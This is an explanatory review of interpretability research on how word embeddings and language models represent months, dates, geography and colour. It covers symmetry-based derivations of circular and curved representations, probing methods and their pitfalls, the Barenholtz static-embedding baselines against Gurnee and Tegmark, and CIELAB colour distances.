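These studies found rough maps in word counts but didn't explain why other subjects produce other shapes, such as circles for months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shapes mathematically for static word embeddings.

They start from a table with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and let P_i and P_j be the overall frequencies of the two words. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i · P_j. The table records how far each pair departs from this:

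M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

The entry is 0 for two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. It is about 0.67 if they appear together twice that often, about −0.67 if half that often, and −2 if never.

Training Word2Vec is roughly equivalent to finding word vectors whose dot products match this table. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vocabulary may have 25,000 words and each vector only a few hundred entries, so the match can't be perfect. An eigenmode of the table is a pattern of values, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The closest match keeps the eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues. Each entry of a word's vector is the word's value in one of these eigenmodes, times the square root of the size of that mode's eigenvalue.

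Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. March and April would have the same entry as April and May, or December and January. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change the entry.

It follows that the eigenmodes are waves. Place the months around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and give the month at angle θ the value cos θ. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of the values of all twelve. Because of the symmetry, the month that is d degrees ahead has the same weight as the month that is d degrees behind, and their values add up to

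cos(θ + d) + cos(θ − d) = 2 · cos d · cos θ

For any given d, this is a fixed multiple of cos θ, so the whole weighted sum is too. The wave therefore keeps its shape and is an eigenmode. The same argument works for sin θ, with the same eigenvalue, and for waves that complete two or more cycles a year. If the two slowest waves, cos θ and sin θ, have the largest eigenvalues, they supply the first two coordinates of each month. The months then lie on a circle, since their coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ).

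### The months, worked out

The size of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as months get further apart. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the fall is close to exponential. If the year has length 2 and the table's entries fall as e^(−distance/σ), adding up the contributions from both ways around the year, the wave with n cycles a year has amplitude

a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²) ), with k_n = πn

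The formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced points, but it is a good approximation for the slowest waves with twelve. Suppose σ is 0.5, which corresponds to three months. For n = 1, σ²k² is 0.25 × 9.87, or 2.47, so the amplitude is √(1/3.47), or about 0.54. For n = 2 and n = 3, it is about 0.30 and 0.21. Here are the resulting coordinates for five months, with January at angle 0:

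| Month | One cycle, cosine | One cycle, sine | Two cycles, cosine | Two cycles, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.54 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 0.54 | −0.30 | 0 |
| July | −0.54 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −0.54 | −0.30 | 0 |
| December | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.15 | −0.26 |

The first two columns of numbers place the months on a circle, with December as close to January as February is. The third column is high in January and July and low in April and October, so in three dimensions the circle bends up and down like the edge of a potato chip. A flat plot usually shows the first two principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Here those are the two one-cycle waves, so the plot doesn't show the bend. They account for about 54% of the variance, and the next two components for about 17%.

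Years don't wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. Having two ends makes the derivation harder, but the result is again a set of waves, though their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The slowest wave completes between half a cycle and a full cycle from the first year to the last. The years therefore form an open curve like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Places vary in two dimensions, so the waves run across a map and the points form a curved sheet. US states are unevenly spaced, so their eigenmodes have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically from a table for the 48 contiguous states, which they filled in using only the distances between the states' centers. As expected, the largest modes changed gradually across the country.

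The researchers compared these predictions with embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve with ripples, and the main modes for the states resembled the predicted ones. When they treated each date, such as "January 1," as a single word, the 365 dates formed the predicted closed curves.

Some dates don't fit the pattern. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so the researchers excluded it when computing the principal components. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences depend on more than the distance between dates.

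Waves in the principal components, such as those for years, are weak evidence that a model has learned anything periodic. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that the simple patterns researchers see after reducing data to a few dimensions can mislead. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes one such case, "phantom oscillations," in which principal components form waves although nothing in the data oscillates. Smooth change over time or space is enough to produce them.

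The order of the points is better evidence. Twelve months can go around a circle in almost 20 million orders, counting clockwise and counterclockwise as the same, so the calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why a weighted sum can recover the coordinate

It may seem odd that a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from waves, since the coordinate rises steadily and waves don't. But a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

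x = (2/π) · ( sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − … )

The first term explains 61% of the variance in x, the first two explain 76%, and the first ten explain 94%. A linear probe can find these weights from labeled examples.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this for evenly spaced points that wrap around. If a probe uses the first r principal components, its squared error, as a share of the variance, falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the reference (1 for dates, 2 for places). To halve the error, a probe needs about twice as many components for dates and about four times as many for places. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a probe needs few directions to put places and dates in rough order, but many more to predict exact values.

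The researchers tested the predicted rate on embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the rest. The error on the training years fell about as predicted. With 60 components, the probe had enough weights to fit all 60 training years exactly, and its error on the test years rose to a peak. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, removed the peak.

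A probe can therefore get a high R² for latitude from a curved sheet made of slow waves, even if the model has no latitude axis. Unlike a list of unrelated country features, such a sheet puts neighboring countries near each other. The curvature may also be one reason probes did so badly when Barenholtz left out whole continents. A weighted sum that follows the sheet closely in Europe and Asia can be far off where the sheet bends away in South America.

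### Deleting every co-occurrence of two months

The circle depends on more than the sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed the information in those sentences by setting the table's entry to 0 for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. When they then computed embeddings with 1,000 entries per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the entries' original values.

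The information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August," and the reverse is true of "beach." Months close together in the year appear near thousands of such words at similar rates. In a smaller test, the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again excluding co-occurrences between months, and still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen," the months came out in the wrong order.

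The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the co-occurrences between months always changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries of the table. With enough seasonal words, the deletion therefore barely affects the largest eigenmodes, which are the ones that a vector of limited length keeps. If each vector had as many entries as there are words, the embeddings would keep every eigenmode and lose this protection against the deletion.

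Word statistics are hard to rule out as the source of a map. If a researcher removed every sentence that mentions two cities, the words for local foods, rivers, sports teams and weather would remain, and these could be enough to put the cities in roughly the right places.

### How far the theory extends to language models

Karkada and colleagues' proofs apply to word embeddings, because the solution that embedding training approaches is known. No one has a comparable formula for a transformer's activations, so for language models the researchers could only compare the predicted shapes with the measured ones. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and for the states they also used EmbeddingGemma, which returns one vector per text. The shapes agreed well, but much of the comparison was by eye.

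Some features of the activations are unrelated to time or space. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the states, the largest component mostly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia," from the others, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Unlike word embeddings, language models also use context. When Karkada and colleagues gave the language model the single word "May," the word's representation was out of place on the circle of months in every layer, as it was in the word embeddings. In the sentence "The month of the year is May," it moved closer to its proper place from layer to layer. The theory for word embeddings doesn't cover this process.

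The proofs also rely on the simplifying assumption that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia about half are negative. The researchers give a weaker assumption under which the waves still follow, though they usually can't predict the overall size of the curves, only the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, provide some evidence on networks other than word embeddings. They trained small autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it, on artificial data whose features were correlated like months of the year, points along a figure eight, or points on a sphere. Nonlinear networks learned much the same patterns as linear ones when the compressed version had two or three numbers, but different patterns when it had more, such as eight. A large nonlinear network may therefore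 not match a theory based on linear algebra, even when its data have the right symmetry.

Even a perfect match in shape wouldn't prove that the cause is the same. A language model is also trained on sentences such as "March comes after February," and could learn the order of the months from them. The deletion test shows that word embeddings don't need such sentences, but Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model without them. Their results show that word statistics are enough to explain the basic shapes, but not how much a language model adds.

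### The right reference for a month is an angle

A score can be misleading if the reference has the wrong shape. Suppose a model's activations contain a perfect circle of months, and a researcher fits a linear probe to the month numbers, from 1 for January to 12 for December. The best possible probe predicts 5.5 for both January and June, and 7.5 for both July and December. R² is only 0.63, even though the circle is perfect, because the month numbers jump from 12 to 1 at New Year and the circle has no matching jump.

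If the researcher instead uses an angle as the reference, with cos θ and sin θ as the two targets, the same activations give an R² of 1. An error of one month is then 30 degrees at any time of year. More components would help the first probe fit the jump, but the jump exists only because of how the months are numbered.

Longitude raises the same issue at the 180-degree line. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several candidate shapes for a language model's representations of cities, including a cylinder. A sphere fitted best, which matches the Earth's shape and suggests that comparing such representations with a flat map of degrees gives them too low a score.

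### Circles that a model uses

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in language models without searching specifically for months or weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, then looked for groups whose activations formed a two-dimensional shape that they couldn't split into simpler parts. Among 1,000 groups from OpenAI's early model GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years all ranked in the top 30, and each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model from 2023, also had circles for weekdays and months.

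A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding two months could mean turning by 60 degrees. The researchers tested models on this arithmetic with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is." Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems right, while Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 also has the circles, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

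Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle in the two larger models. They fitted a probe to predict the cosine and sine of the weekday's angle from the first five principal components of its activation in the prompt. They then moved the activation to another weekday's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If they moved the activation from Monday to Thursday, the model should answer as if the prompt had been about Thursday.

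In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's score. On these prompts, the circle contains nearly everything about the weekday that the later layers need. But all the prompts had the same form, and the experiment doesn't show what the later layers do with the angle.

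### Between Monday and Tuesday

If a circle of weekdays truly represents time, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also correspond to times. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy," caused shifts of about the same size.

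They also intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around." Moving the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They had found a different direction by comparing early and late times, and equally large changes along it moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not along the circle.

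When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. For prompts that left two days possible, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activations moved toward the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days. After the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the weekdays in tens of thousands of web page excerpts formed seven separate clusters.

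For weekdays, the best reference seems to be seven separate states in a circular order. An angle describes which days are neighbors, but a probe's prediction of 20 degrees past Monday doesn't mean Monday evening. This separateness may be specific to weekdays, since language has seven names for them and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues did not test quantities that vary continuously, such as color.

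### Addition in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months by adding numbers rather than by rotating around a circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. The researchers first searched for the part that held the result of the calculation. When they copied this part from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February." It did so about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to make the model write 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of such tests it wrote the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month.

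These tests also distinguish the sum from the month. Both 9 and 21 correspond to September, so a model that only moved around a circle of twelve months would represent them identically, but Llama-3.1-8B produced different numbers for the two. Even when it gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October," it had often computed the right sum. In 63% of the tests on such prompts, the copied activation produced the correct number, which is 30 in this example. Its errors often came from converting the sum to a month, and most of its errors on shorter intervals also came from questions that pass the end of the year.

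The location of the circle is further evidence for this. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token for the month in the question throughout the layers. The model combines the month and the interval at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18 of 32, but the circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The model does use circles for the addition itself, but their lengths match the decimal system. It represents a sum by its position in cycles of several lengths, including 2, 5 and 10. For example, 14 is even, and it is four steps into both the cycle of 5 and the cycle of 10. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of that layer's part of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it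 only to 86%.

These findings are compatible with Engels and colleagues' intervention. The circle stores the month, so moving a point on it in an early layer changes which month the model starts from. Later layers can then convert that month to a number and add without using the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forward, so the circle may play a larger part in other models or in questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

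## Do language models add more than word associations?

If word counts alone can roughly locate cities, the map in Llama-2's activations may be little more than those counts in another form. Critics raised this objection when Gurnee and Tegmark's preprint appeared in October 2023. In a 2026 study, Barenholtz tests it by fitting the same probes to the same names without a language model.

### From a probe to a world model

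Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted two hypotheses. On one, a language model learns a huge collection of correlations. On the other, it learns a compact and coherent model of whatever produced its training text. Their argument for the second runs roughly as follows:

1. A linear probe predicts the coordinates and dates of names it was not fitted on.
2. Its accuracy rises through the first half of the layers and with the size of the model, and a nonlinear probe does hardly any better.
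3. The same directions work for different types of place, and to some extent for countries left out of the probe's training data.
4. Some individual neurons track place or date, although their weights come from text prediction alone.
5. A mere collection of correlations would not produce these results.

The conclusion is that the model has learned more than correlations. The paper gives evidence for the first four premises but doesn't state the last one, and the argument fails without it.

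The conclusion also became weaker between versions. The 2023 preprint said the results supported the view that models learn "literal world models." The 2024 conference version, as Barenholtz quotes it, refers to "the basic ingredients of a world model." Even the preprint said that its authors "conjecture, but do not show" that these ingredients belong to a fuller causal model used for prediction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, is less cautious and takes the plotted map to suggest that the representations go "beyond mere statistical associations."

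The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the data in 2023 but rejected the inference drawn from it. He wrote that correlating cities' locations with what people write about them is "no substitute for a map." People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a system that tracks only such pairings will group these cities correctly. Marcus added that the plotted map puts many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no competent person would make.

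The point about the Atlantic is the weaker of the two. The plot shows the probe's predictions, and a probe that minimizes squared error will place a name it can't identify between the likely locations. The Atlantic is between America and Europe, so an obscure town could be plotted there whether or not the model has a map.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, suggested a better test, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model relies on the probe's map, its answer should be wrong by a corresponding amount. Davis strongly expected that the answer would not show this error.

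An answer distorted in exactly this way would be strong evidence for the map, but a correct answer would prove little. The distance might have appeared in the model's training text, or the probe might have given a distorted picture of a map that the model uses correctly. Models can also answer questions about relations correctly without a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models short descriptions of family trees, rankings and similar structures. The models stored the relations mainly as pairwise links and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in one coordinate system.

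Chen and colleagues tried to address the objection that such findings are only correlational, but their interventions tested whether a model named the right country, not whether it gave the right distance. They also compared distances between countries in a model's activations with distances on the globe, without fitting a probe. Kendall's τ averaged about 0.2, so only about 60% of the pairwise comparisons matched the order on the globe. They describe this result as neither robust nor conclusive.

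### Older models as a baseline

Much of the dispute is about whether older, simpler methods do as well as language models. Liétard and colleagues compared the two in 2021, using 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They fitted the same type of probe to Word2Vec vectors and to activations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all small models by later standards. They scored each probe by its percentage reduction in error relative to a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates.

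With a linear probe, Word2Vec scored 0.50, the larger BERT 0.56 and GPT-2 0.36. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec scored 0.67 and beat every language model. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km. The researchers concluded that language models contained little more geographic information than Word2Vec. But the comparison was uneven, because Word2Vec was trained on at least 100 billion words of news and BERT on only 3.3 billion.

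Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this weak result to the size of the models. They tested much larger ones, but didn't fit their probes to static embeddings of the names in their own datasets. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder found the map unsurprising given earlier work, and argued that such studies need earlier models as baselines.

A suitable baseline can score well above zero even on tasks that don't involve language. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout of a trained network's features for Manhattan intersections predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988. The same readout from a network with random weights reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude.

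### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, world places and historical figures, with the same split into training and test names and the same type of probe, but gave the probes word vectors instead of activations. The vectors came from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText, three static embeddings with 300 numbers per word. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors.

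Because the probe is linear, its prediction from an averaged vector is

predicted latitude = b + (1/n) · (w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the n words, w contains the probe's weights and b is a constant. In effect, each word has one fixed latitude score, and the prediction averages the scores of the words in the name. "San" contributes the same amount to San Francisco as to San Marino. This is about as simple as a function of the words can be. By the standard that Li and colleagues propose for a "learned" world model, whatever it recovers would not count in the language model's favor.

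Averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 and year of death with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57, depending on the embedding. Llama-2-7B had scored 0.88 and 0.79 in the original study. The word vectors' scores are more than half the language model's, but they are a weak baseline because Garg's predictor, which used only the spelling of the names, reached 0.61 and 0.60 on the same two lists.

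Barenholtz also looked for the words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of eastern or western places. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising," and western names to "ucla," "purdue" and "anaheim." None of these words specifies a longitude, but British spelling is common in texts about India or Australia, so a probe can use it to tell east from west.

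Removing the directions spanned by country names from the vectors lowered R² for latitude, initially 0.47, by 0.095. Doing the same with comparable random words lowered it by 0.032. Removing the directions for compass words lowered R² no more than removing those for random words. The geographic signal is spread over much of the vocabulary, which fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that the months still form a circle when every sentence that mentions two months is removed.

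Reducing Llama-2-7B's activations from 4,096 entries to 300 principal components, the same size as the static vectors, lowered R² by no more than 0.02, so the gap isn't due to the activations' larger size. Llama-2-7B's input vectors, averaged over the tokens of a name, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors. The model's layers raise both scores to 0.88, so processing the name in context adds a good deal.

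### Knowing which Springfield

The layers may help partly by identifying which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors can't do this, because every town called "Springfield" shares one vector, and the vector for "Dante Alighieri" is an average of the vectors for two words, one of which also occurs in other people's names.

To isolate the effect of recognition, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. An article's vector comes from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The vector is still fixed, but it represents one identified place or person. The table shows results for the 5,984 places and 4,707 figures in the test that have article vectors.

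| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, km | R², death year | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
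| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and the same training, so the difference between them comes mostly from identifying the right entity. For year of death, this closes 88% of the gap between averaged words and Llama-2-7B, and the remaining difference in R² is too small to distinguish from chance. For places, it closes 64% of the gap in latitude and 54% in longitude, and Llama-2-7B remains clearly ahead.

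The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places in R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7 have almost the same sum of squares as four errors of 3.6. Pythia evidently locates most places much more accurately than the entity vectors do but gets a minority badly wrong, as would happen if it sometimes gave a town the location of its namesake on another continent. Both language models are typically much more accurate on places than any of the static vectors.

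### What a score of 0.9 means

Barenholtz got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude from country labels alone, and these values are also the share of the variance that lies between countries. Knowing each place's exact location could therefore add at most 0.04 to the R² from country labels.

Here, an R² of 0.9 is almost no evidence that a model can distinguish Milan from Palermo, though a score that high usually indicates an accurate measurement. One model could reach 0.9 by identifying each town's country correctly nearly every time, and another by placing every town on a true map with moderate error.

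Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average of its predictions for all places in the same country. This discarded everything the probe had recovered about location within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The discarded detail may still have been useful, because the averaging uses each place's true country and so also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong one.

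The equivalent test for dates is less revealing. Century labels score even higher for year of death, but a century is already a rough date, whereas a country's name doesn't contain a latitude. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29, while the death years on the list have one of more than 400, so the century has to account for over 99% of the variance.

### North and south within a country

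R² barely reflects detail within countries, so Barenholtz's within-country correlations are a better guide. For latitude, the correlation is 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. On the places that have entity vectors, it is 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for the entity vectors. Barenholtz stresses that all of these correlations are low and add little accuracy overall. But the language model's relative lead over averaged word vectors is large, because the averaged vectors contain almost no information about location within a country.

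The differences are larger within continents, where Llama-2-7B's correlation for latitude was 0.80 and GloVe's was 0.33. But country labels alone gave 0.92, so knowing the country again accounts for much of this.

Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.14, and the entity vectors did about as well as Llama-2-7B. This suggests that neither encodes much about when people lived beyond the century, although year of death is an imperfect measure of when someone was active.

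The result most favorable to the language models came when Barenholtz removed country identity from the activations, which took out only a fifth to a quarter of their variance. New probes fitted to the remainder had an overall R² of 0.01 or less, but their within-country correlation for latitude was 0.55 in Llama-2-7B and 0.47 in Pythia.

These two figures are compatible. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of the within-country variance, which is only 4% of the total, so it accounts for about 0.01 of the total variance. The correlation is higher than the original 0.35 probably because the original probe had to use its weights mainly to separate countries, where nearly all the variance is. With the country information removed, the weights can be used to distinguish places in the same country.

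One set of weights therefore sorts north from south in many countries at once, which a list of unrelated country features could not do. Averaged word vectors explain only part of this ability. When Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that these vectors could predict, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing random directions with the same total variance lowered each correlation by 0.01.

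Only the two language models' scores were refitted, so it is unclear how far the entity vectors' score of 0.25 would rise with refitting. The objection about countries also applies to provinces. If the activations contain a feature for Lombardy and another for Sicily, the probe can give each its own weight, since the training data include places from both. Gurnee and Tegmark's test that left whole US states out of the training data is some evidence against this, since the probes still did better than guessing the center of the map.

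### Why missing continents look worse than missing countries

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes still did much better than random guessing when single countries were left out of the training data, but Barenholtz left out whole continents and got a negative R² for every representation, including static vectors. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

The size of the groups explains part of this. A probe fitted without Kenya still has training data from Uganda and Tanzania, but one fitted without the Americas has none from the western half of the Western Hemisphere except some Pacific islands, so it has to extrapolate far beyond its data. Its median longitude error for Llama-2-7B was 152 degrees, roughly what it would have been if the probe had put every American place at the average longitude of the other continents.

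The scores also have different baselines. An R² of 0 normally corresponds to predicting the mean, but in a held-out group test the mean of all the data isn't available to the probe, because one group is missing. Suppose three equally large groups lie at longitudes −90, 0 and 90, and each is held out in turn. A probe with no information always predicts the average of the other two groups, so its predictions are 45, 0 and −45, and its errors are 135, 0 and 135 degrees. The squared errors add up to 36,450, against 16,200 for predicting the overall mean of 0, so R² is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25.

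With k equal groups and almost all the variance between them, the same calculation gives

R² = 1 − (k / (k − 1))²

For five groups this is −0.56. Continents differ in size and vary a good deal internally, so the exact value for Barenholtz's test is different, but it is always below 0. Llama-2-7B's scores for missing continents therefore mean that little or nothing transferred from the other continents, not that the activations were misleading. The proximity error is also less strict, because it depends on how a prediction ranks among the others rather than on squared distance.

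The two tests suggest that the activations place a country in relation to its neighbors, but that a linear probe can't extend this arrangement to a distant continent. This fits both the curved sheet that Karkada and colleagues derive from word statistics and a hierarchy of overlapping regional features. Static vectors did no better overall. The entity vectors scored better than Llama-2-7B for latitude (−0.03) and slightly worse for longitude (−0.68).

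For dates, however, more information transfers in the language models than in the word or entity vectors. In Barenholtz's test with five blocks of death years, a probe with no information should score around −0.5. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, Pythia 0.11, GloVe −0.11 and the entity vectors −0.27. All four scores are well above −0.5, so some information transfers in every case. The gap between Llama-2-7B and the entity vectors is notable because the two had matched on the ordinary test.

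Llama-2-7B's errors also show that the probe can fill a gap between periods in its training data but can't extrapolate past the latest one. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, with earlier and later figures in the training data, the median error was 97 years, about the same as on a random split of the names. For those who died after 1814, the median error was 337 years.

### What the baseline can settle

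Barenholtz's comparison shows that a high R² on new names doesn't require a language model, because fixed vectors reach 0.8 once someone has identified the entity.

Barenholtz acknowledges that this is a large condition. A language model has to work out which town "Springfield" means from the name and the surrounding text, whereas an entity vector is already assigned to a particular town. The lists also come from Wikipedia, so the vectors are built from the same articles that define the test. The paper treats the vectors as proof that associations can be sufficient, not as an equal comparison with the transformer. Names without an entity vector were also harder for the other models. On those places, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude was 0.70, against 0.89 on the others, and GloVe's was 0.34, against 0.48.

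A more basic difficulty is that word associations and a map may not be competing explanations. Language models learn word relations from far more text than GloVe did, and in context. Richer associations would first improve the sorting of places into countries, where most of Llama-2-7B's advantage lies, but so would a true map learned from text. Barenholtz accepts that the comparisons can't fully separate the two and does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

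The theory of co-occurrence makes the contrast look even less sharp. If the names of nearby places appear with similar words in text, then the co-occurrence statistics already have roughly the structure of a map, and a model that compresses them well will have that structure too. A static baseline can show how much of a map is available without a language model, but it can't show that the available part isn't a map.

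The largest model in Barenholtz's study was Llama-2-7B, so the baseline has not yet been compared with the 70-billion-parameter version that produced the original headline score. Behavioral tests suggest that newer models can place coordinates more precisely than by country. In *GPSBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, named the right country for 96.5% of coordinates, the right province for 72.9% and the right city for 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Some decline is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries, but a model that could identify only countries could not name so many provinces correctly. These scores don't show how the models arrive at their answers.

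Barenholtz recommends reporting every probe result alongside results from static embeddings of the same items, and testing cases where an item's location differs from what its associations suggest. For example, French Guiana is part of France and uses the euro, but it borders Brazil. A representation built mainly on national institutions should place it too close to Europe, while one that encodes geography accurately should not. Testing a probe on many such places, with their whole region left out of its training data, would distinguish the two hypotheses better than another high R² on a random split. Chu and colleagues hold out areas within single cities, training models on some districts of Los Angeles and London and testing them on others.

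## How closely do color representations match measured color space?

Color words such as "green" group colors in the same way that country names group places, so they raise some of the same problems. A probe for geography can get most of its score just from knowing which country a place is in. Color space is also a less objective reference than a map, because it describes what people see, while surveyors can measure a city's latitude without relying on anyone's perception of the city.

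### From painted chips to coordinates

Most studies of color words start from the Munsell chart, a standard set of 330 color samples, or chips. An instrument can measure how much light of each wavelength a chip reflects, but the chip's color also depends on the lighting and the viewer's eye. The eye reduces light to three signals, so two paints that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same in daylight and different under a lamp.

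CIELAB, an international standard from 1976, gives each color three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive); and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Computing them requires choosing a light source and a "standard observer," a table of how the average person with normal color vision responds to each wavelength. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) chose a standard daylight and the observer for small patches seen straight on.

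The simplest measure of the difference between two colors is the straight-line distance:

ΔE = √( (ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)² )

For example, the web colors red, orange and blue are at about (53, 80, 67), (75, 24, 79) and (32, 79, −108), so red is 61 units from orange and 176 from blue. The smallest difference people can notice under controlled conditions is about 2.3 units, according to *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026).

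Equal distances in CIELAB correspond only roughly to equal differences in how colors look, and color scientists have revised the distance formula several times. Abdou and colleagues used a version called CMC, and several later studies used one called CIEDE2000. Manufacturers wanted these formulas to check whether two batches of paint or cloth match, so the formulas work best for small differences. They are less reliable for large differences, such as whether red differs more from blue than from green, the kind of comparison that matters for color words.

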